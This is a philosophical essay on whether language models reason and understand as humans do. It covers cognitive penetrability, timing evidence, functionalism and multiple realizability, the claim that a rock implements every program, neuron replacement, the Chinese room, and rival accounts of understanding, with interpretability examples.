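In his 1980 article *Computation and cognition*, Pylyshyn proposed a different kind of test for finding out which operations belong to the architecture. His *What is Cognitive Science?* illustrates the idea with a box of unknown construction that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. A model that did the same would be easy to build, but it would reveal nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which a double pulse is *i*, a single pulse is *e* and the longer pattern is *c*, so the regularity is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". If the box sends German instead, the regularity disappears without any change to the wiring.

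The corresponding test for people is to change what they believe or want and see whether the process changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief or goal. If it does, the process is "cognitively penetrable" and cannot be part of the architecture. Alcohol slows people's reactions, but this isn't penetration because it doesn't work through what they believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. They still look unequal after you have measured them, so whatever produces the illusion is a candidate for the architecture.

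Pylyshyn's main target was a theory of mental images. In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, participants memorised a map of an island, pictured it while focusing on one place, and pressed a button when their attention reached another. The further apart the places were on the map, the longer people took. Kosslyn concluded that mental images have something like spatial extent and that people scan across them. Liam Bannon repeated the experiment with the same result, then changed the instructions so that people only had to give the compass direction between the two places. Distance no longer affected how long they took. In Pylyshyn's view, Kosslyn's participants had been acting out how long they thought a scan should take.

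This is good evidence that people can get information from an image without scanning it. It is weaker evidence that they weren't scanning in the original experiment, because the new instructions set a new task, which people may have done differently. Dawson, who studied under Pylyshyn, concedes that the dispute about mental images continues. He also points out that the test counts an operation as basic when changing people's beliefs has no effect on it, but the experimenter may not have tried a belief that would have an effect.

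A language model's attention formula passes the test trivially, because nothing in a prompt can alter it. The larger operations that the network learned in training are the ones that might resemble human reasoning, and they would need to be tested separately.

### Can timing choose between programs?

Buller raises a more general objection, that reaction times can support one program over another only if type physicalism is true. Cognitive scientists usually assume that every step in a person's thinking is a brain event. According to type physicalism, steps of the same kind are also brain events of the same kind, at least within a species. According to token physicalism, the same kind of step can be one kind of brain event today and another tomorrow.

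Suppose people take longer to solve problem A than problem B. On one theory, A takes fourteen steps and B takes ten. On another, A takes ten and B takes fourteen. The times seem to favour the first theory, but a defender of the second can say that the steps for B happened in faster neurons. Buller cites firing times from 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds. If each step is one firing, B's fourteen steps would take 2.8 milliseconds in the fastest neurons, and A's ten would take 5 milliseconds in the slowest.

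The excuse seems implausible once many people have repeated the experiment many times. Buller agrees, but he thinks a token physicalist cannot say so, because token physicalism gives no reason to expect the same kind of step to take a similar time each time it occurs. Type physicalism explains the regular results because it does lead us to expect similar times. Even then, if A and B call for different kinds of steps, we need to know which brain states go with which steps before we can predict the times. Buller concludes that psychologists cannot discover the mind's programs without studying the brain.

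Timing evidence therefore needs an extra assumption, but it can be weaker than type physicalism. We only need to assume that each kind of step takes a roughly constant time. That could be true even if the same kind of step involved different brain events, just as two makes of computer can carry out an instruction equally fast with different circuits. Pylyshyn treats this assumption as something to test, by checking whether conclusions drawn from reaction times agree with those from other methods.

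Buller's point has more force when one of the two reasoners is a machine. A step that is slow for a person may be fast for a machine, so the two could follow the same program and still be slow on different problems. Modern studies that compare people with reasoning models mostly count the tokens in a trace instead of measuring seconds, but this leaves open whether a token corresponds to a step.

Buller adds in a note that the timing of consciously controlled thought varies greatly with tiredness, nerves and distraction, so he trusts reaction times only for automatic processes. Thinking aloud works only for slow, deliberate processes, such as solving the marble problem. For that sort of reasoning, a person's spoken steps may be better evidence than the time taken.

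### Mimicry

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal what form people's mental representations take. A theory consists of a representation and the processes that operate on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose one program stores the two possible boxes of marbles as rows in a diagram and another stores them as sentences. If the second has suitable operations for reading and rewriting its sentences, it can do whatever the first does. Timing may not distinguish them either. For example, Sternberg's results also fit a process that compares all the digits at once but runs more slowly when there are more of them.

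Pylyshyn answers that this would be a problem for every science. One could reconcile every observation so far with a flat earth by adjusting enough physical laws, but nobody concludes from this that the earth's shape is unknowable. A theory that must be adjusted after each new observation does not explain anything.

He also argues that psychologists can use more than one kind of behaviour. Some of it, such as the answer to a sum, is what the model should output. Other behaviour, such as the time taken or the remarks made along the way, is evidence about how the person produced the answer. A program that printed "723,970, after twenty minutes" would match the person's answer and time, but it would not model someone who took twenty minutes, because the printed time would be unrelated to how much work the program did.

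This reply rules out many contrived theories, but it does not guarantee that only one will be left. The persistence of the dispute about mental images suggests that Anderson had a point about that case. However, his argument applies only to behaviour. Researchers can also look inside a language model and, to a lesser extent, a brain, so they may be able to distinguish two systems that behave alike.

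### Grain and human variation

All these comparisons depend on how finely we describe the process. If "solve the problem" counts as one step, every person and program that got the DONALD sum right went through the same process, but no two people have ever solved it in the same way if we count each hesitation and glance at the page as a step.

Newell and Simon worried that a description with very large steps may hide the problem-solving inside one of them. They also worried that very small steps look arbitrary, because the description has broken up the plan that explains them. Their rule was that a basic step can be as complicated as you like, as long as it does not involve solving a problem. Pylyshyn finds this too vague to apply, since we would already have to know where problem-solving occurs. His own criteria can draw very fine distinctions. Under one of them, searching a list from left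 to right and searching it from right to left are different procedures, although many theorists would call them the same. He admits that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for being a basic operation.

There is probably no single correct level of detail for comparing human and artificial reasoning, so it is sensible to choose one for a stated purpose before making the comparison. A teacher who wants to know why pupils get a sum wrong needs to break the reasoning into smaller steps than an employer who wants to know whether people check their work. Choosing the level afterwards makes it too easy to find the likeness or difference one hoped for.

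How closely a machine should match people depends on how much people differ from each other. The people Van der Henst and colleagues studied solved the marble problems in different ways, and it would be odd to require a machine to resemble people more closely than they resemble each other. Newell and Simon's figure of 75 to 80 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a second person's graph would have matched the first. The program did remarkably well if that match would have been 50 per cent, but fell short if it would have been 95.

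A fair test would therefore fix a grain and a measure of agreement, and then compare three averages:

- *H*, the agreement between one person and another
- *M*, the agreement between the machine and a person
- *C*, the agreement between a person and a program known to work differently

If *M* is about as high as *H*, and *C* is clearly lower, that is evidence that the machine shares the process at that level of detail. If *C* is as high as *H*, the measure is too coarse to show whether the process is shared.

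Averages can mislead here, because a machine that blended diagrams with suppositions might agree fairly well with everyone without working the way any person does. It is better to compare the machine separately with the people who use each strategy. In a related argument, Buller says that if the links between computational steps and brain states differ across individuals, timing evidence can support theories about individuals but not a theory of human thinking in general.

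The same standard applies to those who deny equivalence. A difference between a machine and one person proves little if two people could differ as much. For example, the language models that Mondorf and Plank tested never drew diagrams, but any one of their answers could have come from a person, since most of the human strategies didn't use diagrams either. The models differ from people as a group only when all their answers are considered together, and that difference may exist because the people had pencil and paper.

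## Does it matter what a reasoner is made of?

The definition of strong equivalence refers to operations, memory and algorithms, but not to neurons or chips. It therefore presupposes that the same procedure can run on either. Philosophers usually defend this assumption by appealing to functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is.

*Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

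| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to state 2 | Coke; go to state 1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in state 1 | Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

The machine is in state 2 when it has received five cents towards the next Coke. Physically, state 2 could be a raised lever, a charge in a circuit or a note kept by someone hiding inside, as long as it connects coins and Cokes as the table requires. Functionalists don't think this machine has desires, but the simplest functionalist theory is that a similar, far larger table describes a person, and that being in pain, for instance, is being in one of the states in that table.

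Functionalists define a mental state by its inputs, its outputs and its connections to other inner states. Behaviourists had tried to use only inputs and outputs. But a list of stimuli and responses can't define thirst, because whether a thirsty person opens the fridge depends on whether she thinks there is a drink in it.

### The argument from multiple realizability

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the classic argument for functionalism in 1967, in a paper reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). His opponents held that each kind of mental state is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Applied to hunger, his argument runs:

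1. If hunger is a physical-chemical state, all hungry animals are in that state.
2. Octopuses and mammals both get hungry.
3. The physical-chemical state that goes with hunger is very probably different in the two.
4. Therefore hunger is very probably not a physical-chemical state.

Putnam admits that the third premise could be false. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are almost identical in structure, so evolution might also have produced the same chemistry of hunger twice. But his opponents would be refuted by even one mental state that two species share and that has a different chemistry in each.

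On Putnam's view, the two hungry animals share a rough functional organisation. We call an animal hungry because of how it behaves, and similar behaviour is much stronger evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry. He proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A table like the Coke machine's could describe this state, but with probabilities instead of fixed outcomes. The hypothesis doesn't require any particular material, and Putnam notes that even a body with a soul could satisfy it.

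Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to whole sciences. Economists have laws about monetary exchange, and people have exchanged money by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list of unrelated things joined by "or". Nobody expects to find that list in a law of physics, and its absence doesn't count against the laws of economics. Fodor thought psychology was probably related to neurology in the same way that economics is related to physics. He also thought it increasingly likely that psychological descriptions could apply to automata that neurological descriptions don't fit.

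None of this shows that any existing machine reasons. To show that one does, someone would have to describe the organisation that reasoning requires and then show that the machine has it. Even for pain, Putnam only sketched the organisation, which included preferences, an ability to learn from experience and sensors that normally signal damage. He called working out the details a utopian task.

Organisation may not be enough for every mental state either. Block points out that a newly created cell-for-cell copy of you would have your organisation but could not remember your childhood, because it never had one. He therefore applies functionalism only to states that depend on what is inside the person.

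### Too many minds or too few

Block's main objection begins with a robot that looks like you. Inside its head, signals from the sense organs turn on lights, and buttons control the muscles. A crowd of little men watches the lights and a card on the wall that shows the current state. Each man has one job. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together they carry out the table that describes you, so the simplest version of functionalism implies that the robot has your mental states. In the better-known version, the population of China takes the place of the brain's neurons.

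Block takes such cases to show that functionalism is too "liberal", meaning that it attributes minds to things that lack them. We might define pain by common sense, as a state that results from skin damage and causes both a cry of "ouch" and worry, which in turn wrinkles the brow. A simple device with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recorder could meet this definition without feeling anything. If we instead base the definition on a detailed scientific psychology of human beings, and describe the inputs and outputs as signals in neurons, we exclude the device but also any thinking creature without neurons. Block calls this fault "chauvinism", and functionalists had made the same objection to the brain-state theory. He argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

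Putnam's theory already had a clause that would exclude the robot and the nation. He required that nothing capable of pain have parts that are themselves organised for feeling pain, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. The clause gives the answer Block wants, but it is hard to see why a mind's parts must be mindless. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives a better reply to Block. It is no less strange that a hundred billion neurons produce a mind, and yet they do, so finding it strange that a nation could have a mind is poor evidence that it couldn't.

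The case is also weaker when applied to reasoning. If the nation worked through the marble problem and changed its answer when a premise changed, it would be natural to doubt that anything felt satisfied, but less natural to doubt that an inference had taken place.

The dilemma does apply to reasoning. A definition that requires human limits on memory is too narrow, and one that requires only correct answers is too broad, because it would count an answer key as a reasoner. We need more than functionalism to choose a definition between these two.

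### Are there many real cases?

A difference in material is not enough for multiple realization. Block notes that wood, metal and glass can all have the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average energy. Similarly, two corkscrews of different designs may both work by screwing into the cork and pulling. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini contrasts such corkscrews with a spring mousetrap and a glue mousetrap. He counts only the mousetraps as a case of multiple realization, because they achieve the same result by different mechanisms.

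Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple realizability revisited*, argue that the supposed cases of multiple realizability in psychology arise because philosophers use a broad criterion to decide that two animals are in the same mental state and a fine one to decide that their brains are in different states. Anyone who describes hunger broadly enough for people and octopuses to share it should describe their brains as broadly, and may then find a similarity there too. A detailed comparison of the brains should come with an equally detailed comparison of hunger, which differs between the two species in what the animal looks for and how. Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do and by comparing species, which would be strange if the same function routinely had unrelated physical bases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*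 also lists Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro among the critics who doubt that the phenomenon is as widespread as philosophers have assumed.

One reply is that the evidence should come from traits that evolved separately. Sungsu Kim (2002) argues in *Testing Multiple Realizability* that the many similarities different species' brains inherited from a common ancestor are irrelevant. This seems right, since two copies of one design can't show whether another design would have worked. A second difficulty is that nobody has a common scale for how detailed mental and neural descriptions are. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on the Brains blog, notes that vision, colour vision and three-colour vision run clearly from coarse to fine, and asks what the matching series for brain tissue would be.

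Bechtel and Mundale's criticism weakens Putnam's third premise, because two brains may differ in chemistry in ways that don't matter to hunger. It does much less to show that silicon could not support reasoning, since the rarity of multiple realization among related animals is weak evidence about machines. Their demand for matching levels of detail also applies to comparisons between people and language models.

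### Does a rock run every program?

In the 1967 paper, Putnam remarked in passing that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. In 1988 he used a version of this idea to argue against functionalism, giving a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every program of a certain kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out the proof and answers it.

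Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a program that alternates between two states, A and B. Because its surroundings keep changing, the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let *s*₁ be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the range in the second, and so on up to *s*₇. Now define two new states of the rock:

*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

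Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. If *a* stands for A and *b* for B, the rock has run the program. The same method works for any program that takes no input. John Searle similarly argued that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If these arguments are right, the claim that a machine implements human reasoning is empty, because the wall implements it too.

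Chalmers replies that implementing a program takes more than going through the right sequence once. The system would have to move from *a* to *b* however it had reached *a*. Had the weather changed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state with no label. The system must also be able to make the transitions that did not come up. If the program includes a rule that C leads to D, the system must have a physical state that would lead to the one labelled D, even if the program never reached C in that run.

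Putnam's original proof fails under these conditions, but Chalmers shows that a modified version still works. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is any part that reliably passes through a series of states, and the dial is any part that stays where it is put, which could be a mark on the surface. For each dial position, the clock goes through a separate series of states, which can be matched to the states the program would go through from a different starting point. The rock then implements every program that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such programs are too simple to describe a mind, because each state can lead to only one other.

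Programs with input can branch, so the system must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never received. This requirement still isn't enough. Suppose one program answers 0 to every number, and another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If a machine running the first program also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, we can label its states so that it implements the second, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

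Chalmers's solution is what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ] and each item in the list corresponds to a separate region of the physical system. For every possible combination of the regions' values, each region must next take the value the program requires. Someone who wanted to cheat by keeping records would now need every region to record the contents of all the others. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as long, which is more than any rock or wall could store. Chalmers concedes that an impossibly large system could still meet his definition without really running the program, and he leaves this as an open problem.

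Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, agrees that implementation depends on causes but thinks that Chalmers's automata leave out too many of them. He imagines a machine of steel and rubber that reads T or F on a paper tape and prints the opposite. Its reading head is so worn that it tears the paper. One can't predict the tear from a description of the machine as an automaton, because that description leaves out wear. It also leaves out how long each step takes. Yet psychologists use brain injuries and reaction times to find out which program a person is running. Miłkowski also argues that redescribing every machine as the same type of automaton misses its actual causal structure and so allows arbitrary labels again. He would require something like an engineer's blueprint, with parts that one can identify without knowing what they are supposed to compute.

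Chalmers could accept the point about wear and say that a machine that tears its tape has stopped running the program. Discovering a program may also require more than running it does. Chalmers and Miłkowski disagree more seriously about the requirement on parts. A geologist examining the rock would never list "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" among its components, so Miłkowski's rule excludes it. Chalmers avoided this argument because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he thinks that having a mind should be an objective matter. Miłkowski's rule seems good enough for choosing between hypotheses about a real machine, because in practice scientists often agree about what the parts are.

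### When does a network implement human reasoning?

Unlike the rock, a language model responds differently to different inputs, has many parts that can vary separately, and undoubtedly implements the program its engineers wrote. We don't yet know whether it also implements a procedure that people use. It could do both, because, as Chalmers points out, one physical system can implement several automata at once.

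A researcher might record a model's internal vectors while it solves the twelve marble problems, label one pattern "there is a white marble" and another "so there is no red one", and report that the model went through the human steps. With thousands of numbers in each vector and only twelve problems, she could probably have found patterns to fit almost any series of steps, so her labels may not describe how the model reasoned.

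The debate about rocks suggests some tests she could run. She could fix the labels using some problems and check whether they still fit on others. She could put the network into its supposed "white marble" state when the premises don't support it, and check whether it then rules out the red marble. She could also change that state and check whether the state for an unrelated marble stays the same. Her case would also be stronger if another researcher had picked out the labelled patterns as components for independent reasons. Without such tests, the word "implements" adds little to the observation that the answers match.

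Sceptics face a similar difficulty, because a researcher who finds no human procedure under one labelling of a network's states might still find one under another.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995) argues that a machine with the same organisation as a person, down to the individual neuron, would also have the same conscious experience. His argument concerns how things feel, but people sometimes use it to support much broader claims about AI.

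David Chalmers imagines watching a basketball game and seeing the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. He then imagines that surgeons replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then replace a second, and continue until his whole brain is silicon. At each stage the system has the same organisation and behaves in the same way. If the final system feels nothing, then his experience either disappeared suddenly at one of the replacements or faded gradually over many of them.

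- Experience vanishes all at once, when some particular neuron goes. This would be an abrupt break unlike anything in the known fundamental laws of nature.
- Experience fades gradually. Halfway through there would be someone, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees a tepid pink but sincerely reports a bright red. Joe is rational, attentive and in touch with his surroundings, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels.

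Chalmers finds both possibilities so implausible that he rejects the supposition that led to them. His answer to Block's nation is that replacing neurons with tiny people instead of chips gives the same result.

A second argument concerns what kind of experience the silicon system has. Suppose it sees blue where the original person sees red. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so the series must contain two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in the first of these two as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch would make the apple on the desk look blue instead of red, and flipping it back would make it look red again, but the person would notice nothing, because the processing would be the same in both positions. Chalmers considers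 this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

Searle discussed a similar operation and described another possible outcome, in which the patient goes blind and wants to say so but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing would produce these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and it would be odd to suppose that the chips are producing the patient's horror at their effects.

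This answer depends on the premise that a person's beliefs can't change unless the brain's functioning changes. The premise is reasonable, but it is close to what functionalists say about belief, so the argument can't persuade someone who doubts that organisation is enough for belief or judgment. It has more force against those who accept that organisation is enough for judgment but think that experience depends on the material. They would have to explain how a person's judgments could fail so completely to match their experience.

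Chalmers claims that, as a matter of natural law, two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. He does not claim that it would be contradictory for their experiences to differ. His principle also does not imply that silicon can do what neurons do. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle leaves open that only neurons and similar cells can have the required organisation.

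The principle also sets a demanding standard for sameness. Two systems must have corresponding components, with corresponding states that depend on each other in the same way, in enough detail to fix everything the system is disposed to do. No language model matches any human being in this way. Engineers did not copy its connections from anyone's brain, and its layers don't correspond one to one with groups of neurons. Its dispositions also differ from any one person's, since it will answer questions in dozens of languages and on more subjects than any one person has studied. The replacement argument therefore gives no reason to think that a language model has experiences or reasons as people do. It gives no reason to deny this either, because having the same organisation is supposed to be sufficient, not necessary. Putnam, for example, had no doubt that an octopus feels pain, though it isn't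 a functional duplicate of a person.

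## Is running the right program enough for understanding?

By the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that could answer questions about unstated details in a story. For example, if a man in a story orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying, any reader will infer that he didn't eat it. The programs could answer such questions by consulting a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that these programs literally understood the stories. A functionalist could agree, provided the programs had the right organisation.

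Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that no program could be enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to the third batch. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands out answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers in the two languages look equally good, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese.

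The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. If the right program is enough for understanding, there is a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore the right program is not enough.

Searle believed that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines that do. He left open whether Martians made of different materials could think too. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees. For example, he understood French less well than English, and German less well still, but he thought the computer understood nothing at all.

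### Who is supposed to understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and this whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises everything and does all the work in his head, so that he can even leave the room. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

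Even if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, something in his head might. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that part of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the person could not solve them. David Cole asks what would happen if people put personal questions to the room in Chinese, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, and his memories and beliefs would not influence them. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone other than Searle. On this version of the reply, usually called the virtual mind reply, Searle's report that he doesn't understand Chinese doesn't show that no one does.

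Neither point shows that anyone in the room understands. Searle fairly asks for a positive reason to think so, and complains that his critics can offer only the correct answers and the program that produces them. By that standard, he says, his stomach would understand too, because at some level of description it also runs programs. But the room answers questions correctly and a stomach doesn't, so the critics have at least some evidence for understanding in the room that they don't have for the stomach.

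Searle's argument depends on the inference that if the man does not understand, nothing in the room does. He makes this inference when he says that "the computer has nothing more than I have". But the man does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody had claimed that the processor itself understood.

### Cameras, pipes and other people

Defenders of the robot reply concede that the program is not enough by itself. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle welcomes the concession, then imagines himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows at most that a connection running through a little man is the wrong kind. Searle also again infers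 that the whole system doesn't understand because the man doesn't, but the robot might know what is in front of it even if the man inside doesn't. The thought experiment leaves open how such connections could give words their reference.

The brain simulator reply supposes that the program reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the symbols with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and having the man open and close valves according to the program. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. His argument now rests on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no longer on what the man knows about Chinese. That intuition is no better evidence than Block's intuition about the population of China.

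Searle's better argument is that a simulation needn't have the powers of the thing it simulates. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), he notes that a program simulating a stomach will not digest a pizza. But a program simulating a pocket calculator really does add. To use the comparison, we would first have to know whether understanding is more like digestion or addition.

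The last of these replies is that we judge whether other people understand by how they behave, so we should judge computers in the same way. Searle answers that he is not asking how we know that people understand, but what we attribute to them when we say they understand. He says it can't be only computation with the right output, because that can occur without understanding. This answer depends on his argument that this happens in the room. He does concede that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to assume that it understood until we learned that it was following a formal program. So he accepts behaviour as evidence of understanding, but thinks that knowing how the robot works would override it.

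### From form to content

Searle later restated the argument so that it depends less on the man:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules apply to symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

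The room now serves only to support the third premise. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) reply that this premise is almost the same as the conclusion, and that a thought experiment can't establish it. They compare the argument to an imagined objection to James Clerk Maxwell. Maxwell proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and declares Maxwell refuted. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is about 10¹⁵ times too low for the eye to see. Similarly, they say, the Chinese room may seem to contain no meaning only because we don't yet know what meaning consists of.

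Searle answers that magnets have physical powers, while symbols considered as symbols have none except to bring about the next step of the program. But a running program is a physical process. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody of Searle's argument, in which recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle could reply that appealing to the machine's physics gives up the claim that only the program matters. That would be right if functionalists were appealing to silicon in particular, but they appeal to a pattern of causes that very different machines can share.

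Searle's other reply is harder to rebut. While shuffling the Chinese symbols, he could decide to read them as moves in a chess game, and someone at the window could read them as stock-market predictions. The causal pattern rules out many readings, because symbols can be read as chess moves only if they behave as chess moves would. But it may leave more than one, just as the reasoning in the marble problem doesn't settle which colours it is about. The third premise is therefore quite plausible for words like "hamburger", but less so for "if" and "or", whose meanings may consist largely in the inferences they allow.

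### A room without a rulebook

Searle's rulebook would have to include a method for doing arithmetic, though most people probably picture it as something like a phrasebook. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a questioner could ask for the answer to any sum, and no list of questions and answers could cover the infinitely many possible sums.

Language models have no rulebook of this kind, since nobody wrote them rules about Chinese or restaurants. Churchland and Churchland argued in 1990 that a trained network turns one list of numbers into another without applying rules to symbols. They concluded that the Chinese room argument, even if sound, would not apply to such a network. Searle replied with the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's nodes and connections, though none of them understands Chinese.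 He added that one man could do all the work in sequence, because a serial machine can compute anything a parallel machine can.

The Churchlands answered that no neuron in a brain understands English either. They also calculated that a gym with one person for each neuron and each connection in a human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 earths. They thought that if someone built such a system and it matched the brain's pathways, the default assumption should be that it would think.

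Searle was right that networks don't escape his argument. A language model runs on ordinary digital computers, and a man with enough paper could work through its calculations. For a model with 70 billion weights, each token would take roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, which is more than 4,000 years of work at one operation a second without sleep. Nearly all his rules would be for multiplying and adding numbers, so his ignorance of Chinese would be even weaker evidence than in the original room that the whole system doesn't understand it.

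The network does weaken another of Searle's claims, that any meaning a computer seems to have is only in the minds of its programmers and users. This was plausible for Schank's programs, because people had typed in everything they contained about restaurants. The engineers who build a language model don't know in advance what it will learn or how it will store what it learns, so they have to study the model to find out, much as they would study an animal.

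### Understanding as a feeling

Searle relied on clear cases of understanding and of its absence, so he didn't need to define the term. Without a definition, though, it is hard to say whether a language model is a clear case of either.

One view is that understanding is a conscious experience. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle, holds that even a robot whose symbols connect with the world would lack the feeling of understanding. On this account, a language model understands only if it has experiences, and no exam can show that it has them.

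The account fits the difference between Searle's English and his Chinese, but it fits other cases badly. A student can feel certain that she follows a proof and then be unable to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reverse case, in which someone hears "what is the sum of 5 and 7" and has the experience of being asked for 10 plus 14, but is in the right computational state and answers 12. This person seems to have understood the question, despite the strange experience.

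In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. The essay distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, from access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley thinks that understanding sometimes needs access consciousness and that current models can have it, but does not claim that they have phenomenal consciousness. Masley also compares thinking to lifting, which only people and animals used to do and forklifts now do too.

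Forklifts clearly lift, because lifting just means getting something off the ground. Someone who thinks understanding is partly a feeling will deny that it is like lifting. But people often draw inferences without being aware of the steps, which supports Masley, at least about the process. This doesn't settle whether grasping the result has to be conscious.

### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers such as Alison Hills connect understanding with what a person can do. Someone who understands why the man in the restaurant didn't eat his hamburger can explain the reason, recognise a similar case involving a cold pizza, and say what would probably have happened if the hamburger had been good. By this standard the man in the room doesn't understand the Chinese story, since he can't do any of these things himself, but the room as a whole does, because Searle stipulated that its answers were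 as good as a native speaker's.

Current language models also do these things for many subjects, so on this account they understand a great deal, though not everything they discuss. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. It says models lack a second kind, human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. On the ability account, this second kind adds something to understanding but is not required for it.

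A harder problem for this account is that explanations may be poor evidence of the ability. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) observes that people have long taken a fluent explanation as a sign that an expert grasps the causes. A language model has been trained on countless explanations and could reproduce their style without being able to apply their content. Some students do this too, and teachers check for it by setting new problems. What-if questions are more informative than requests to explain, provided the answers aren't in the training text.

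### Understanding as grasping connections

On a third account, understanding something means grasping how the facts about it depend on one another. The abilities are then only signs of understanding, which makes it relevant to look inside the model, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) do in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

Their clearest example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

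The researchers found that it had learned to treat the numbers as rotations of a circle. In simplified form, it gave each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* the score

Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* takes five different values. For 55 + 71 and *c* = 13, the bracket is 113, so every rotation is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much. With *k* = 50 it would score −0.94. Adding several such scores singles out the right answer. During training, a penalty on large weights then removed the memorised sums, which the network no longer needed.

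Beckmann and Queloz call this "principled understanding" because one compact method connects all the facts. Yet a pocket calculator also has a compact method that covers every sum, and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. The network discovered its method, while an engineer gave the calculator one. That is an important difference in their histories, but it isn't obvious why it should affect what they now grasp. It seems better to say that the network grasps one connection and lacks most of the others a person would have, such as the connection with clocks.

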